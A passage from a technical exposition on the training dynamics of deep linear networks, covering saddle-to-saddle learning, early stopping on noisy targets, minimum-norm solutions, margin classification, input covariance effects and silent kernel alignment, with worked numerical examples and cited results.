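Their lower bounds have the same form. As the two modes get closer in size, r − 1 shrinks, and the threshold falls exponentially in 1/(r − 1) at depth 2 but only as a power of r − 1 in deeper networks.

The bounds are loose, but solving the mode equation numerically gives exact thresholds. With f = 0.9 and g = 0.1, the largest starting values of w are:

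| Depth N | Modes of size 2 and 1 | Modes of size 1.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | 4 × 10^-21 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.00009 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0007 |

Learning modes of size 1.1 and 1 separately requires initial layer weights of about 6 × 10^-11 at depth 2, 0.045 at depth 3 and 0.16 at depth 4. The depth-2 value is too small to use in practice, but the values for three and four layers are ordinary small weights.

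Gissin and colleagues proved the thresholds for a simplified model in which each output coefficient is the Nth power of a single weight. They also showed that a deep linear network follows the same equations if its layers all start as the same multiple of the identity, the teacher is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and the loss covers the whole matrix.

### From saddle to saddle

Each mode stays small for a while and then grows suddenly, so the loss falls in steps. For the teacher with modes 2 and 1, the loss stays near 2.5 while W is almost zero, drops to 0.5 when the network learns the strong mode, and drops to 0 when it learns the weak mode. On the plateaus at 2.5 and 0.5, the weights are close to saddle points of the loss. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and the rank of W typically rises by one at each step.

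In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved a result for random initial weights scaled by α, in the limit where α goes to zero. They did not assume aligned or balanced weights. In this limit, gradient flow leaves the saddle at the origin along a path on which the whole network behaves as if every hidden layer had a single unit. That path starts in the direction given by the top singular vectors of the loss gradient at W = 0, whose largest singular value must be unique. For whitened inputs this gradient is −M, so the network learns the strongest teacher mode first. The escape time is of order log(1/α) at depth N = 2 and α^{−(N−2)} for N > 2, in agreement with the mode equation.

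The theorem holds with probability 1 up to depth 3. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues could guarantee only a probability of at least ½, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it. They left the later steps, from rank 1 to rank 2 and so on, as a conjecture. Proving them would require showing that the path does not reach the next saddle along an unlucky direction. In deeper networks, the loss also has a more complicated shape around that saddle than around the origin.

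Experiments support this account. Jacot and colleagues trained a network of depth 4 and width 100 to complete a 10×10 matrix of rank 3, and the loss showed three plateaus. Corlouer and colleagues trained a network of depth 6 with gradient descent, and it learned the five singular values of its teacher in descending order. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) adds that the sequence ends as soon as W has enough rank to fit the data. With a whitened input and every output observed, that happens only when W contains every teacher mode, but it can happen earlier with partial data.

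### Finite steps

Gradient descent with finite steps learns the modes in the same order if the steps are small enough. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, proved this for two layers in the limit where the initial layer weights, e^{−δ}, go to zero and time is measured in units of δ. In this limit each logistic curve becomes a step, and the mode of size s jumps from 0 to s at rescaled time 1/s. Between jumps, W is the best fit to the data among matrices of the rank reached so far (reduced-rank regression). Their theorem also allows correlated inputs if the covariance and the input-output correlation nearly share their input directions.

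*Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues, 2021) analyses gradient descent at any depth N ≥ 2 on a symmetric teacher, with every layer starting at α times the identity. For small α, its convergence proof requires a step size below 1/[(3N − 2)s_1^{2−2/N}], where s_1 is the teacher's largest singular value. For s_1 = 2, this limit is 0.125 at depth 2, 0.057 at depth 3 and 0.035 at depth 4. For N > 2, the number of steps before a mode with singular value s starts to grow rapidly is roughly proportional to α^{−(N−2)}/s, as in gradient flow.

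In one run by Chou and colleagues, a two-layer network learned a 200×200 matrix with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, starting from α = 0.01 with a step size of 0.01. The logistic curve reaches half of each eigenvalue after about 60, 110 and 460 steps, respectively. The researchers tracked the effective rank, which is the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. It first fell to 1 and then rose through plateaus at 1, 1.5 and 1.6, the effective ranks of the best approximations of rank 1, 2 and 3.

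Gissin and colleagues extended the depth-2 threshold to gradient descent, so depth-2 networks still need extremely small initial weights when trained with finite steps.

In the limit of many layers, the mode equation becomes dw/dt = N w²(s − w), so a mode that starts at a small w(0) stays small for a time of about 1/(N s w(0)). Saxe and colleagues estimated that the best step size shrinks in proportion to 1/(N s²). The number of steps is the ratio of the two, of order s/w(0), which is large for a small start but does not keep growing with depth. They checked this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with networks of 2 to 99 weight matrices whose modes all started at 0.001. When they tuned the step size separately for each depth, the learning time levelled off as layers were added.

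### When does the order affect the result?

With whitened inputs, complete outputs and no noise, the teacher M is the only perfect fit, so the order of learning does not change the end point at any depth. Exceptional initializations can still prevent the network from reaching M. Chou and colleagues proved that if every layer starts at α times the identity, the network recovers only the teacher's positive eigenvalues and sends the others to zero. If one layer starts at a slightly smaller multiple, the network recovers all of them.

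The order changes the result of stopping early. One-layer regression started from zero learns all modes at the same rate, so stopping it early gives a scaled-down copy of the teacher. A deeper network stopped between two rises has learned the strong modes almost fully and the weak ones hardly at all, so W is close to the best low-rank approximation of the teacher. This is useful if the weak modes come from noise, but it loses real signal if they carry any.

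### Noisy targets

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, analysed training on noisy targets from low-rank teachers. Their training inputs formed an orthonormal basis of the input space, and they added independent Gaussian noise to every target. A network of any depth therefore converges to M plus a noise matrix if trained long enough. They scaled the noise so that the singular values of the noise matrix fill the range from 1 − √A to 1 + √A, where A is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. Their main simulations had 100 inputs and 50 outputs, which gives a range from 0.29 to 1.71.

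Noise changes how the teacher's modes appear in the training data. A mode below A^{1/4}, or 0.84 in these simulations, leaves no detectable trace. A mode above this threshold appears with an inflated size of √[(1 + s²)(A + s²)]/s, and with singular vectors that only partly match the teacher's. The alignment in the table is the product of the overlaps of the left and right singular vectors. The best value for the network to give the mode, for the lowest error on new inputs, is s times this alignment:

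| Teacher mode | Size in the training data | Alignment | Best value for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.92 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

For a teacher of rank 1, the best time to stop is therefore when the growing mode passes its best value. With a teacher mode of 2, a two-layer network that starts at 10^-4 passes this value, 1.63, at about t = 2.3 on its way to 2.37. The test error relative to the teacher's squared size is then about 0.33 if the noise modes are still small. If training continues, the mode overshoots and the noise modes grow, so the test error rises while the training error keeps falling. In the simulations, a rank-1 teacher produced one sharp early drop in test error and a rank-3 teacher produced several.

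With a higher-rank teacher, one stopping time has to serve every teacher mode. Suppose the teacher has modes of strength 3 and 2. When the weaker mode reaches its best value of 1.63, the stronger one is already close to 3.25, well above its best value of 2.75. Even without any noise modes, a two-layer network starting from 10^-4 reaches a test error of about 0.23 at best, while setting each mode separately to its best value would give 0.21. Lampinen and Ganguli proposed an algorithm that adjusts each mode separately. It computes the singular values of the training data, shrinks those that stand out from the noise, and sets the rest to zero. They proved that it does at least as well as gradient descent stopped at the best time.

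According to the mode equation, depth should help keep noise out. Suppose the weights start aligned with the noisy data and every mode starts at 10^-4. When the data mode of 2.37 reaches half its size, the largest noise mode, of size 1.71, has reached 0.13 in a two-layer network but only 0.004 in a three-layer one. A network with random initial weights must also learn the singular vectors, and Lampinen and Ganguli found that this takes much longer in deeper networks. With four weight matrices, alignment finished only around the time the singular values rose, so the best stopping time came much later than for an aligned start, but the lowest test error was almost the same.

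The same reasoning explains why networks learn random targets more slowly than structured ones. Replacing the targets with random numbers of equal variance spreads that variance over many modes. The strongest of these is much weaker than the teacher's modes, so the network takes longer to learn its first mode.

Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, studied a teacher with a single output. Such a teacher is a row vector with only one mode, so the order of learning comes from the inputs. A finite sample of random inputs varies more in some directions than in others, and training fits the low-variance directions last. Overfitting is worst when the number of examples equals the number of parameters, because many directions then have a variance just above zero and the fitted weights amplify the noise along them.

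In the 2017 preprint of this study, Advani and Saxe (2017) derived an approximate best stopping time for one-layer regression from zero weights. Along an input direction with sample variance λ it is

t = log(1 + λ·SNR)/λ,

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise. For λ = 1, raising SNR from 5 to 50 moves the best stopping time from 1.8 to 3.9, so cleaner data justify longer training, but only logarithmically. Stopping at the best time came within 3% of the test error of the best possible penalty on the squared weights, which no other method can beat when both the teacher and the noise are Gaussian.

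Adding layers changed little when the network had one output. For small initial weights, Advani and Saxe reduced the training of such a deep network to the one-layer equations multiplied by a factor shared by all input directions. This factor slows learning at first and then speeds it up, but it does not separate the directions the way extra layers separate the modes of a higher-rank teacher.

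## Does depth change the final answer in ordinary regression?

When the data determine the teacher completely, depth changes the order of learning but not the final solution. In situation (b), the training set has fewer independent inputs than input coordinates, so many linear maps fit it perfectly. If the initial weights are small, networks of any depth that fit the data end close to the minimum-norm solution.

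### The frozen part of the first layer

Let P be the matrix that projects an input vector onto the span of the training inputs. It leaves every training input unchanged and sends every vector perpendicular to them to zero. Since Σ is the average of xx^T over the training set, Σ(I − P) = 0. The gradient for the first layer is

∂L/∂W_1 = (W_N ⋯ W_2)^T (W − M) Σ,

so each of its rows is a combination of training inputs. Multiplying it by I − P gives zero, and therefore, at all times,

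W_1(t)(I − P) = W_1(0)(I − P).

Training never changes how the first layer treats input directions that are missing from the training set.

At a perfect fit, Wx = Mx for every training input, which means WP = MP. Adding the part of W outside the span gives

W = MP + W_N ⋯ W_2 W_1(0)(I − P).

This formula holds at every depth and every initial scale, for any run that ends in a perfect fit. The data determine the first term. The second is the first layer's initial weights on the missing directions, multiplied by the trained upper layers. The rows of the two terms are perpendicular, so their sums of squares add, which makes MP the minimum-norm solution.

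The first layer contributes a factor of size α to the leftover, and the upper layers stay bounded, so the leftover vanishes as α tends to 0. The upper layers stay bounded because layers that start small stay almost balanced. At the end of training, the singular values of W_N ⋯ W_2 are therefore close to σ^{1−1/N}, where σ runs over the singular values of MP. As α tends to 0, the final map of every run that fits the data approaches MP.

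### One training example

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with target y = 2. The teacher could be (2, 0), (0, 1) or any other row vector that gives 2 on this input. The minimum-norm solution is the multiple of x that fits, 2x/‖x‖² = (0.4, 0.8). At every depth, the solution that gradient descent reaches tends to this one as α tends to 0.

For a finite α, the leftover points along (2, −1), the direction perpendicular to x. Suppose every hidden layer has one unit and every upper layer starts at α. The first layer starts with a component α along (1, 2)/√5 and another along (2, −1)/√5. The second component never changes, and the conservation law keeps all the other weights equal, so the end point follows exactly:

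| Initial scale α | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.294, 0.353) | (1.246, 0.377) | (1.223, 0.389) |
| 0.1 | (0.489, 0.755) | (0.485, 0.758) | (0.482, 0.759) |
| 0.01 | (0.409, 0.796) | (0.408, 0.796) | (0.408, 0.796) |

The initial scale matters far more than the depth here, though depth affects the leftover more when the target is large. With y = 20, the leftover has size α with one layer, 3.0α with two and 5.2α with four.

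The part of W that corresponds to the frozen part of W_1 still changes during training. In the two-layer network with α = 0.1, the component of W along (2, −1)/√5 grows from 0.01 to 0.095, because the second layer grows and multiplies the frozen weight. One-layer regression has no upper layers, so this component keeps its initial value.

### Does the run fit the data?

The argument so far establishes where a run ends if it fits the data, but not that it will fit them. From some starting weights, such as all zeros, gradient descent never reaches a perfect fit. A complete theorem must therefore also prove that the loss reaches zero, and the published results need their assumptions for this step.

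For one output and any depth, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, proved both parts for gradient flow. They assumed linearly independent training inputs and hidden layers as wide as the input, and started each layer at α times a fixed matrix. The loss goes to zero if two conditions hold at the start:

- W_j W_j^T − W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} has no negative eigenvalue, for j = 1, …, N − 2.
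- W_{N−1} W_{N−1}^T − W_N^T W_N has all its eigenvalues at or above α²λ, for some λ > 0.

These matrices are conserved, so the conditions hold throughout training. They keep the smallest singular value of W_{N−1} ⋯ W_1 at or above (α²λ)^{(N−1)/2}, so the gradient for the last layer can vanish only at a perfect fit. Training therefore cannot stall at a saddle, but it may be slow, because the guaranteed rate is proportional to (α²λ)^{N−1}. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, that factor is 0.01 at depth 2 and 0.000001 at depth 4.

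The second part of the theorem needs neither condition. If the fixed starting matrices lead to a perfect fit, the end point tends to the minimum-norm solution as α tends to 0. The order of the limits matters, and here training runs to completion before α shrinks.

Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and any number of outputs. They found two conditions, each sufficient for the loss to fall exponentially. In the two-weight example, the loss falls at a relative rate of 2√(λ² + 4z²), where λ is the conserved difference a² − b² and z is the product ab. This rate stays above zero if λ is not zero, or if z starts so close to its target that it can never reach zero.

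The matrix version of the second condition requires the initial error to be smaller than the smallest singular value of the training targets. Tiny weights don't meet this condition when the targets have rank 2 or more, because their initial error is about as large as the target matrix. Tiny weights can still meet the first condition, which concerns the imbalance between the second layer and the trainable part of the first. Random weights meet the first condition with probability one if there are at least as many hidden units as independent inputs and outputs combined.

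### Reaching the minimum-norm solution exactly

The limit α → 0 is not the only way to remove the leftover. Min and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer reaches the minimum-norm solution exactly, at any scale, if it fits the data and its initial weights satisfy

W_2 W_1(I − P) = 0 and P W_1^T W_1(I − P) = 0.

The first equation means that the initial map sends the missing input directions to zero. The second equation means that the first layer sends the missing and observed directions to perpendicular directions in the hidden layer. The second layer learns only from hidden vectors that the training inputs produce, so it never acquires weights on the hidden directions reached from the missing ones.

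The first condition would be enough in one-layer regression, but it is not enough with a hidden layer. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit is trained on the single example x = (1, 2), y = 2. Its second layer starts at 0, and its first layer starts with a component of 1 along x and a component of 1 perpendicular to x. The network initially computes the zero map, but training ends at (1.05, 0.48) instead of the minimum-norm solution (0.4, 0.8).

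In general these conditions depend on the data, but at any depth they hold for every dataset if the last layer starts at zero and every other layer starts as a multiple of the identity. The hidden layers then don't mix inputs perpendicular to the training data with inputs in its span, and the last layer's weights on the perpendicular inputs stay at zero. With one output, this start also meets the convergence conditions of Yun and colleagues, so the network reaches (0.4, 0.8) at every depth and for every α > 0.

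Width can partly replace a small initial scale because random vectors in a high-dimensional hidden layer are almost perpendicular, so the two conditions hold approximately. When the hidden layer has h units and the initial weights are random with variance 1/h, Min and colleagues bounded the distance between the trained network and the minimum-norm solution by a constant times 1/√h. The constant grows exponentially with the size of the targets.

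The frozen component also stays fixed when the steps are finite, because each update to W_1 adds only combinations of training inputs to its rows. Gruber and Avron (2024) used this in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* to show that if the rows of W_1 start in the span of the inputs, they stay there throughout gradient descent. Any run that converges to a perfect fit then ends at the minimum-norm solution, regardless of how the other layers start. Their proof is for networks with one output and assumes convergence to a perfect fit, which they note can fail at a saddle point. The simplest start of this kind sets the first layer to zero and the upper layers to nonzero values.

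Gruber and Avron also found initial weights for which a network with one hidden layer behaves as if that layer had a single unit. With d inputs and n examples, they could train n + 2 parameters in place of the network's d² + d weights. The smaller model follows the same path during training, and it predicts no better than any other method that ends at the minimum-norm solution.

### What the data and the teacher contribute

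With noise-free targets, the limiting solution MP depends on the sample covariance only through its null space, the directions orthogonal to every training input. The training inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a different covariance from (10, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), but both pairs span the same plane, so they lead to the same solution. The variances and correlations within the span affect the speed and order of learning.

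The formula does not depend on the teacher's rank. If the only training input is (1, 1), the rank-2 teacher with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives the same target as the rank-1 teacher with every entry equal to 1.5, so a network ends at the same W for both.

A preference for low rank could not change this. Every perfect fit satisfies WP = MP, and multiplying W by a projection cannot raise its rank or its nuclear norm. MP therefore has the lowest rank, nuclear norm and sum of squares of all the fits. Since MP minimizes all three, ordinary regression cannot show which of them a deep network minimizes. A rank-1 teacher does not help the network recover the missing directions either. If M = uv^T, the network ends at u(Pv)^T, which contains only the part of v in the span of the inputs.

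### Fitting noisy targets

If the targets contain noise and the training inputs are linearly independent, a perfect fit is still possible, but it also fits the noise. The first term in the formula for W becomes the minimum-norm fit to the noisy targets, which is MP plus a term that depends only on the noise and the inputs. This noise term is the same for every perfect fit, so neither depth nor the initial weights can change it.

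Chatterji and Long (2023), in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, used this to compare test errors. They measured excess risk, the test error minus that of the best linear map. Their upper bound for a deep linear network that fits the data is the bound for the minimum-norm solution plus a term proportional to the squared size of the leftover. It covers any depth and any number of outputs, and holds with high probability for suitably random inputs and noise. The excess risk of the minimum-norm solution depends on the input covariance.

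The theorem compares upper bounds, so a deep network could do better in a particular case. This would require its leftover to resemble the teacher in the missing directions, which is unlikely with random initial weights.

Chatterji and Long also proved convergence from a random start in which the first layer's weights have standard deviation α, the last layer's have standard deviation β, and the layers between are the identity. If the network is wide enough, β is large enough and α is at most 1, the loss falls to zero with high probability, at a guaranteed rate proportional to β². The extra risk is at most of order α² and disappears when the first layer starts at zero. Only the first layer has to start with small weights, so this avoids the very slow convergence of networks whose layers all start with small weights.

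Chatterji and Long simulated three-layer networks trained on 100 noisy examples. The excess risk was close to that of the minimum-norm solution when either the first or the last layer started near zero, and higher when the initial weights were large. They could not prove the result for a small last layer, but the conditions of Min and colleagues may explain it. The columns of a wide random first layer are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so the layer acts much like a multiple of the identity, and both conditions almost hold when the last layer starts near zero.

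### Classification

In classification, depth also leaves the solution unchanged for the networks considered so far, but for a different reason. Suppose each training input x has a label y of 1 or −1, and the network has a single output wx, whose sign is the predicted label. A common training loss is the sum of exp(−y wx) over the examples. If some w classifies every example correctly, the data are separable, and scaling up that w always lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite w, so the weights grow without limit during training, and the direction in which they grow determines the classifier.

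For one layer, w converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This classifier is the minimum-norm solution, the w with the smallest sum of squares such that y wx ≥ 1 for every example. As Yun and colleagues recount, Gunasekar and colleagues extended this result in 2018 to fully connected linear networks of any depth, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. They assumed that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and the gradient converge in direction. Ji and Telgarsky removed these assumptions in 2019 and 2020. Yun and colleagues gave another proof, which requires only that the loss falls below 1 at some point. Every example is then classified correctly, because a misclassified example would add at least 1 to the loss.

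By the conservation law, the imbalance between layers stays constant while the layers grow without limit. The imbalance and the frozen part of W_1 therefore become negligible, so the limit direction does not depend on the initial scale. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the exponential loss. In the limit, w points along a combination of those examples, each multiplied by its label, which characterises the maximum-margin classifier.

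Diagonal networks can reach solutions other than the minimum-norm one in regression too, depending on their initial weights. Each layer of a diagonal network multiplies every input coordinate by its own weight, so w_i is a product of N numbers and no two coordinates mix.

The two architectures reach different solutions because they need different amounts of squared weight to produce the same w. In general, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing their sum of squares at a fixed margin. In a fully connected network of depth N, the smallest sum of squares that produces w is N‖w‖^{2/N}. This increases with ‖w‖ at every depth, so among the w that achieve the margin, the same one minimizes it at every depth. In a diagonal network the smallest sum is N Σ_i |w_i|^{2/N}, and the w that minimizes it depends on the exponent. As N grows, |w_i|^{2/N} approaches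 1 if w_i is nonzero and 0 otherwise, which favours sparse solutions.

For example, take two inputs with label 1, (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4). The cheapest diagonal network with a margin of 1 computes:

| Depth | Cheapest w | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.76, 0.76, 0.61) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2.5) | 1 |

A fully connected network ends in the direction of the first row at every depth.

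Training does not always find the solution with the smallest penalty. At depth 3 and above the problem is non-convex, and the theorem of Yun and colleagues for diagonal networks guarantees only convergence to a stationary point. In this example (1, 1, 0) is still a local minimum at depth 3, so a network could end there. The theorem also assumes that the gradient converges in direction. Yun and colleagues claimed in an earlier version that this assumption was unnecessary, but withdrew the claim because the proof contained an error.

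These limits can take a very long time to appear. Yun and colleagues trained two-layer networks on two examples, (1, 2) with label 1 and (0, −3) with label −1. The maximum-margin direction for this data is (1, 2). After two million steps the loss was about 0.00001, but the direction of w still depended noticeably on the initial weights.

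## What does the input covariance change?

A wide deep linear network that starts from small weights and fits its data ends close to a map that depends on the input covariance Σ only through the directions missing from the training inputs. The path to that map depends on all of Σ. Unequal input variances can reverse the order in which the network learns the teacher's modes, and can make the weights grow in one direction and then turn to another. Covariance can also change the final map when a hidden layer is too narrow to represent the whole teacher or when the inputs are rescaled before training.

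### Small weights follow MΣ

When W is near zero, the loss gradient (W − M)Σ is approximately −MΣ. Training from small weights therefore depends at first on the input-output correlation MΣ, not on the teacher M alone. A theorem by Jacot and colleagues on the escape from the origin implies that W first grows along the top singular vectors of MΣ. If the inputs are whitened, MΣ equals M.

If a teacher has one output and weights (1, 1), and the two input coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 9 and 1, then MΣ = (9, 1). The network's weights therefore start out almost entirely on the first coordinate, although the teacher uses both equally. W has to turn through the 39 degrees between (9, 1) and (1, 1) before it fits the data.

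### When the teacher's modes match the inputs

The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal directions of the inputs, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. W does not need to turn if every right singular vector of the teacher is a principal direction. From an aligned start the modes then evolve separately, and the loss is the sum of ½λ(s − w)² over the modes, where λ is the input variance along the mode. The whitened mode equation gains a factor λ:

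dw/dt = N w^{2−2/N} λ(s − w).

The variance λ changes how fast a mode is learned but not its final value s. While w is small, the speed depends on s and λ only through their product sλ, which is the mode's singular value in MΣ. If all modes start at the same value, a network with two or more layers learns them in decreasing order of sλ. In one-layer regression each mode follows s(1 − e^{−λt}), so the order depends on λ alone.

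At depth 2, as Gidel and colleagues showed, each mode still follows a logistic curve, with 2sλ in place of 2s as its growth rate. The table gives two teachers with two modes each, all starting at w(0) = 10^-4:

| Teacher | Mode size s | Input variance λ | sλ | Loss the mode removes, ½λs² | Half learned at t = (depth 2) | Half learned at t = (depth 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 10.4 |
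| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

For teacher A, the network learns the weaker mode first, the reverse of the whitened order. For teacher B, it first learns the mode that removes less loss, because the loss a mode removes scales with s², while its early learning speed scales with s. The same mismatch appears in networks that combine two sensors, where *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) calls it "superficial modality preference". In its toy example, the sensor the network learned first reduced the loss less than the one it learned second.

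Teacher B is also an exception to the result of Gidel and colleagues that W is the best fit of its rank between two jumps. With unequal variances, this result holds only if the modes have the same order by sλ as by s²λ. The orders agree for whitened inputs, and also for a linear autoencoder, whose targets are its own inputs, because every s is then 1. They differ for teacher B, where W contains the mode of size 1 after the first jump and has a loss of 4.5, while the rank-1 map with the mode of size 3 has a loss of 2.

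Gidel and colleagues measured how far real data depart from the matched case, on a scale where 0 is an exact match. The mismatch was about 0.03 for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 0.17 for a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. The assumption of whitened inputs fits these data much worse, with a mismatch of about 0.7 on a similar scale. However, the paper's limit theorem covers none of these datasets, because it holds only for mismatches of order 10^-18 when the layer weights start at about 0.007.

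### Narrow hidden layers

A network whose narrowest hidden layer has r units can compute only maps of rank r or less. If the teacher's rank is higher, no choice of weights gives W = M, and the best available map depends on the covariance. The loss is half the sum of the squared entries of (W − M)Σ^{1/2}, where Σ^{1/2} is the symmetric positive matrix whose square is Σ. Minimising it means approximating MΣ^{1/2} by a matrix of rank r, and the best approximation keeps the r largest modes. With [·]_r for that truncation, the best map is

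W = [MΣ^{1/2}]_r Σ^{−1/2}.

Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026), in *On Reduced Rank Regression*, proved this formula in transposed form, including for singular Σ. They also showed that it agrees with a solution that Izenman published in 1975, for which they could find no proof. Izenman's solution projects the outputs of the ordinary least-squares fit onto the r directions in which they vary most. For a noise-free teacher and an invertible Σ, the best rank-r map therefore keeps the r directions in which the teacher's outputs vary most.

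For the 2×2 teacher with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and whitened inputs, the best rank-1 map has 1.5 in every entry. If the first input coordinate has variance 4 instead of 1, the best rank-1 map has rows (1.87, 1.62) and (1.21, 1.05). Its loss on these inputs is 0.77, compared with 1.25 for the map with 1.5 in every entry.

A narrow layer can also make the network replace the mode it learned first. When a two-layer network with one hidden unit and small random weights learns teacher B, W first approaches the mode of size 1, which has the larger sλ, and the loss plateaus near 4.5. But the best rank-1 map contains the mode of size 3. Baldi and Hornik's result on the loss surface also covers narrow hidden layers, so the point W first approaches is a saddle. From almost every start, gradient flow leaves it and replaces the mode of size 1 with the mode of size 3.

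### Silent alignment

When the teacher's modes do not match the principal directions, the weights turn during training. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, studied this turn through the tangent kernel K(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step on the input x′ changes the network's output at x. The kernel is the dot product of two gradients of the output with respect to all the weights, one at x and one at x′.

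If the kernel stayed fixed, training would amount to kernel regression, which predicts the output at x as a weighted sum of K(x, x′) over the training inputs x′. In a network with small weights the kernel changes greatly. For two layers and one output it is

K(x, x′) = x^T W_1^T W_1 x′ + ‖W_2‖² x^T x′.

The second term treats all input directions alike, while the first can come to favour some of them.

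Suppose the inputs are whitened and the teacher is sβ^T, where β is a unit vector in the span of the training inputs. Within a time of order 1/s, the part of the weights aligned with β outgrows the random remainder, and the kernel becomes proportional to x^T(I + ββ^T)x′. The weights are still tiny, so the loss has barely changed. After a time of order log(1/α)/s, the weights become large enough to fit the data and the loss drops. The kernel then grows in size without changing shape.

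Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, because the kernel takes its final shape before the loss decreases noticeably. The time alignment takes does not depend on α, so smaller initial weights separate it more clearly from the drop in loss. The trained network then matches kernel regression with its own final kernel, up to an error that vanishes as α goes to zero.

Depth strengthens the final alignment but makes it less clearly separated in time from fitting. With N layers, the final kernel is proportional to x^T(I + (N − 1)ββ^T)x′. For N > 2, the times needed for alignment and fitting both grow with α^{−(N−2)}, so smaller initial weights no longer separate the two. In simulations of three-layer networks, alignment still occurred before the loss had halved.

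When the network has several outputs, every mode must also align before the strongest one begins to fit. In a two-layer network, this requires 1/s_min to be well below log(s_max/α²)/s_max, where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the teacher. For singular values of 1 and 0.1, α must be well below 0.007.

When the input variances are unequal, the first layer initially grows along Σβ, which is also the kernel's favoured direction. A perfect fit requires the first layer to point along β, so it has to turn while the loss is falling. The kernel therefore also changes shape during the fitting stage.

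In a linear network, the final function still agrees with kernel regression on the final kernel. That kernel only adds a preference for β, which does not change the fit because the minimum-norm solution already points along β. In a nonlinear network, such a preference may change the fit.

In one 2021 experiment, Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer network with nonlinear ReLU activations to separate 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel had aligned by about t = 50, but the loss began to change only at about t = 300. The network's predictions on new images closely matched those of regression with the final kernel, but not with the initial one.

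They then varied the whitening on 1,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10 by raising each eigenvalue of the covariance to a power between 0 (fully whitened) and 1 (unchanged). When the eigenvalues were more unequal, the alignment kept changing while the loss fell, and the trained network differed more from regression with its final kernel. The final kernel still predicted the network much better than the initial kernel did.

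### One dominant input direction

Atanasov and colleagues derived the early direction Σβ and the final direction β, but not the path between them. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, worked out this path for the covariance

Σ = σ²(I + ρμμ^T),

where μ is a unit vector. The inputs have variance σ²(1 + ρ) along μ, which is called the spike, and σ² in every perpendicular direction. The teacher has one output and is a unit vector β, whose cosine to the spike is A = μ^Tβ. The network has two layers and small random weights. The numbers below use σ = 1.

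The spike multiplies the teacher's component along μ by 1 + ρ, so the cosine between Σβ and μ is

(1 + ρ)A / √(1 + ((1 + ρ)² − 1)A²).

For A = 0.3 and ρ = 20, the teacher lies 73 degrees from the spike, but the weights start to grow in a direction only 9 degrees from it (a cosine of 0.99).

To follow the whole run, let v_1 be the unit vector along Σβ, and let v_2 be the perpendicular unit vector in the plane of Σβ and β. First-layer weights on input directions outside this plane never grow beyond their initial size. The remaining first-layer weights and the second layer grow along a single direction in the hidden layer, up to an error of order α. One number is therefore enough for each: p for the first layer's weight on v_1, q for its weight on v_2, and a for the second layer. By the conservation law, a² is almost equal to p² + q², which eliminates a and leaves two equations:

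dp/dt = c√(p² + q²) − (λ_1 p − νq)(p² + q²)

dq/dt = (νp − λ_2 q)(p² + q²)

Here c is the length of Σβ, λ_1 and λ_2 are the input variances along v_1 and v_2, and −ν is the covariance between them. For A = 0.3 and ρ = 20, the values are c = 6.4, λ_1 = 20.6, λ_2 = 1.4 and ν = 3.0. Watanabe and colleagues proved that the solution of these two equations stays within order α of the full network at all times. They also trained a network with 30 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10,000 examples, and its path closely matched the equations.

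In the early phase only p has a term that does not shrink with the cube of the weights. It grows exponentially at rate c, while q stays of order p³ apart from its tiny starting value. The growth levels off near p = √(c/λ_1) after a time of about

log(c/(λ_1 α²)) / (2c).

With α = 10^-5 this is 1.7 in the example, against 11.5 without the spike.

The later phase begins once p is large enough for the term νp to drive q. The speed now depends mainly on λ_2, the much smaller variance along v_2. Watanabe and colleagues bound the time q takes to reach a given share of its final value, provided that p stays at or above its own final value. In the example, the bound for 95% is 4.2. Meanwhile, p falls from about 0.56 to 0.44 and q rises from nearly 0 to 0.90, so W rotates by 64 degrees.

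How much work remains for the later phase depends on A. At the end of the early phase W is roughly the best multiple of v_1, which leaves the share 1 − c²/(λ_1(1 + ρA²)) of the initial loss. For ρ = 20:

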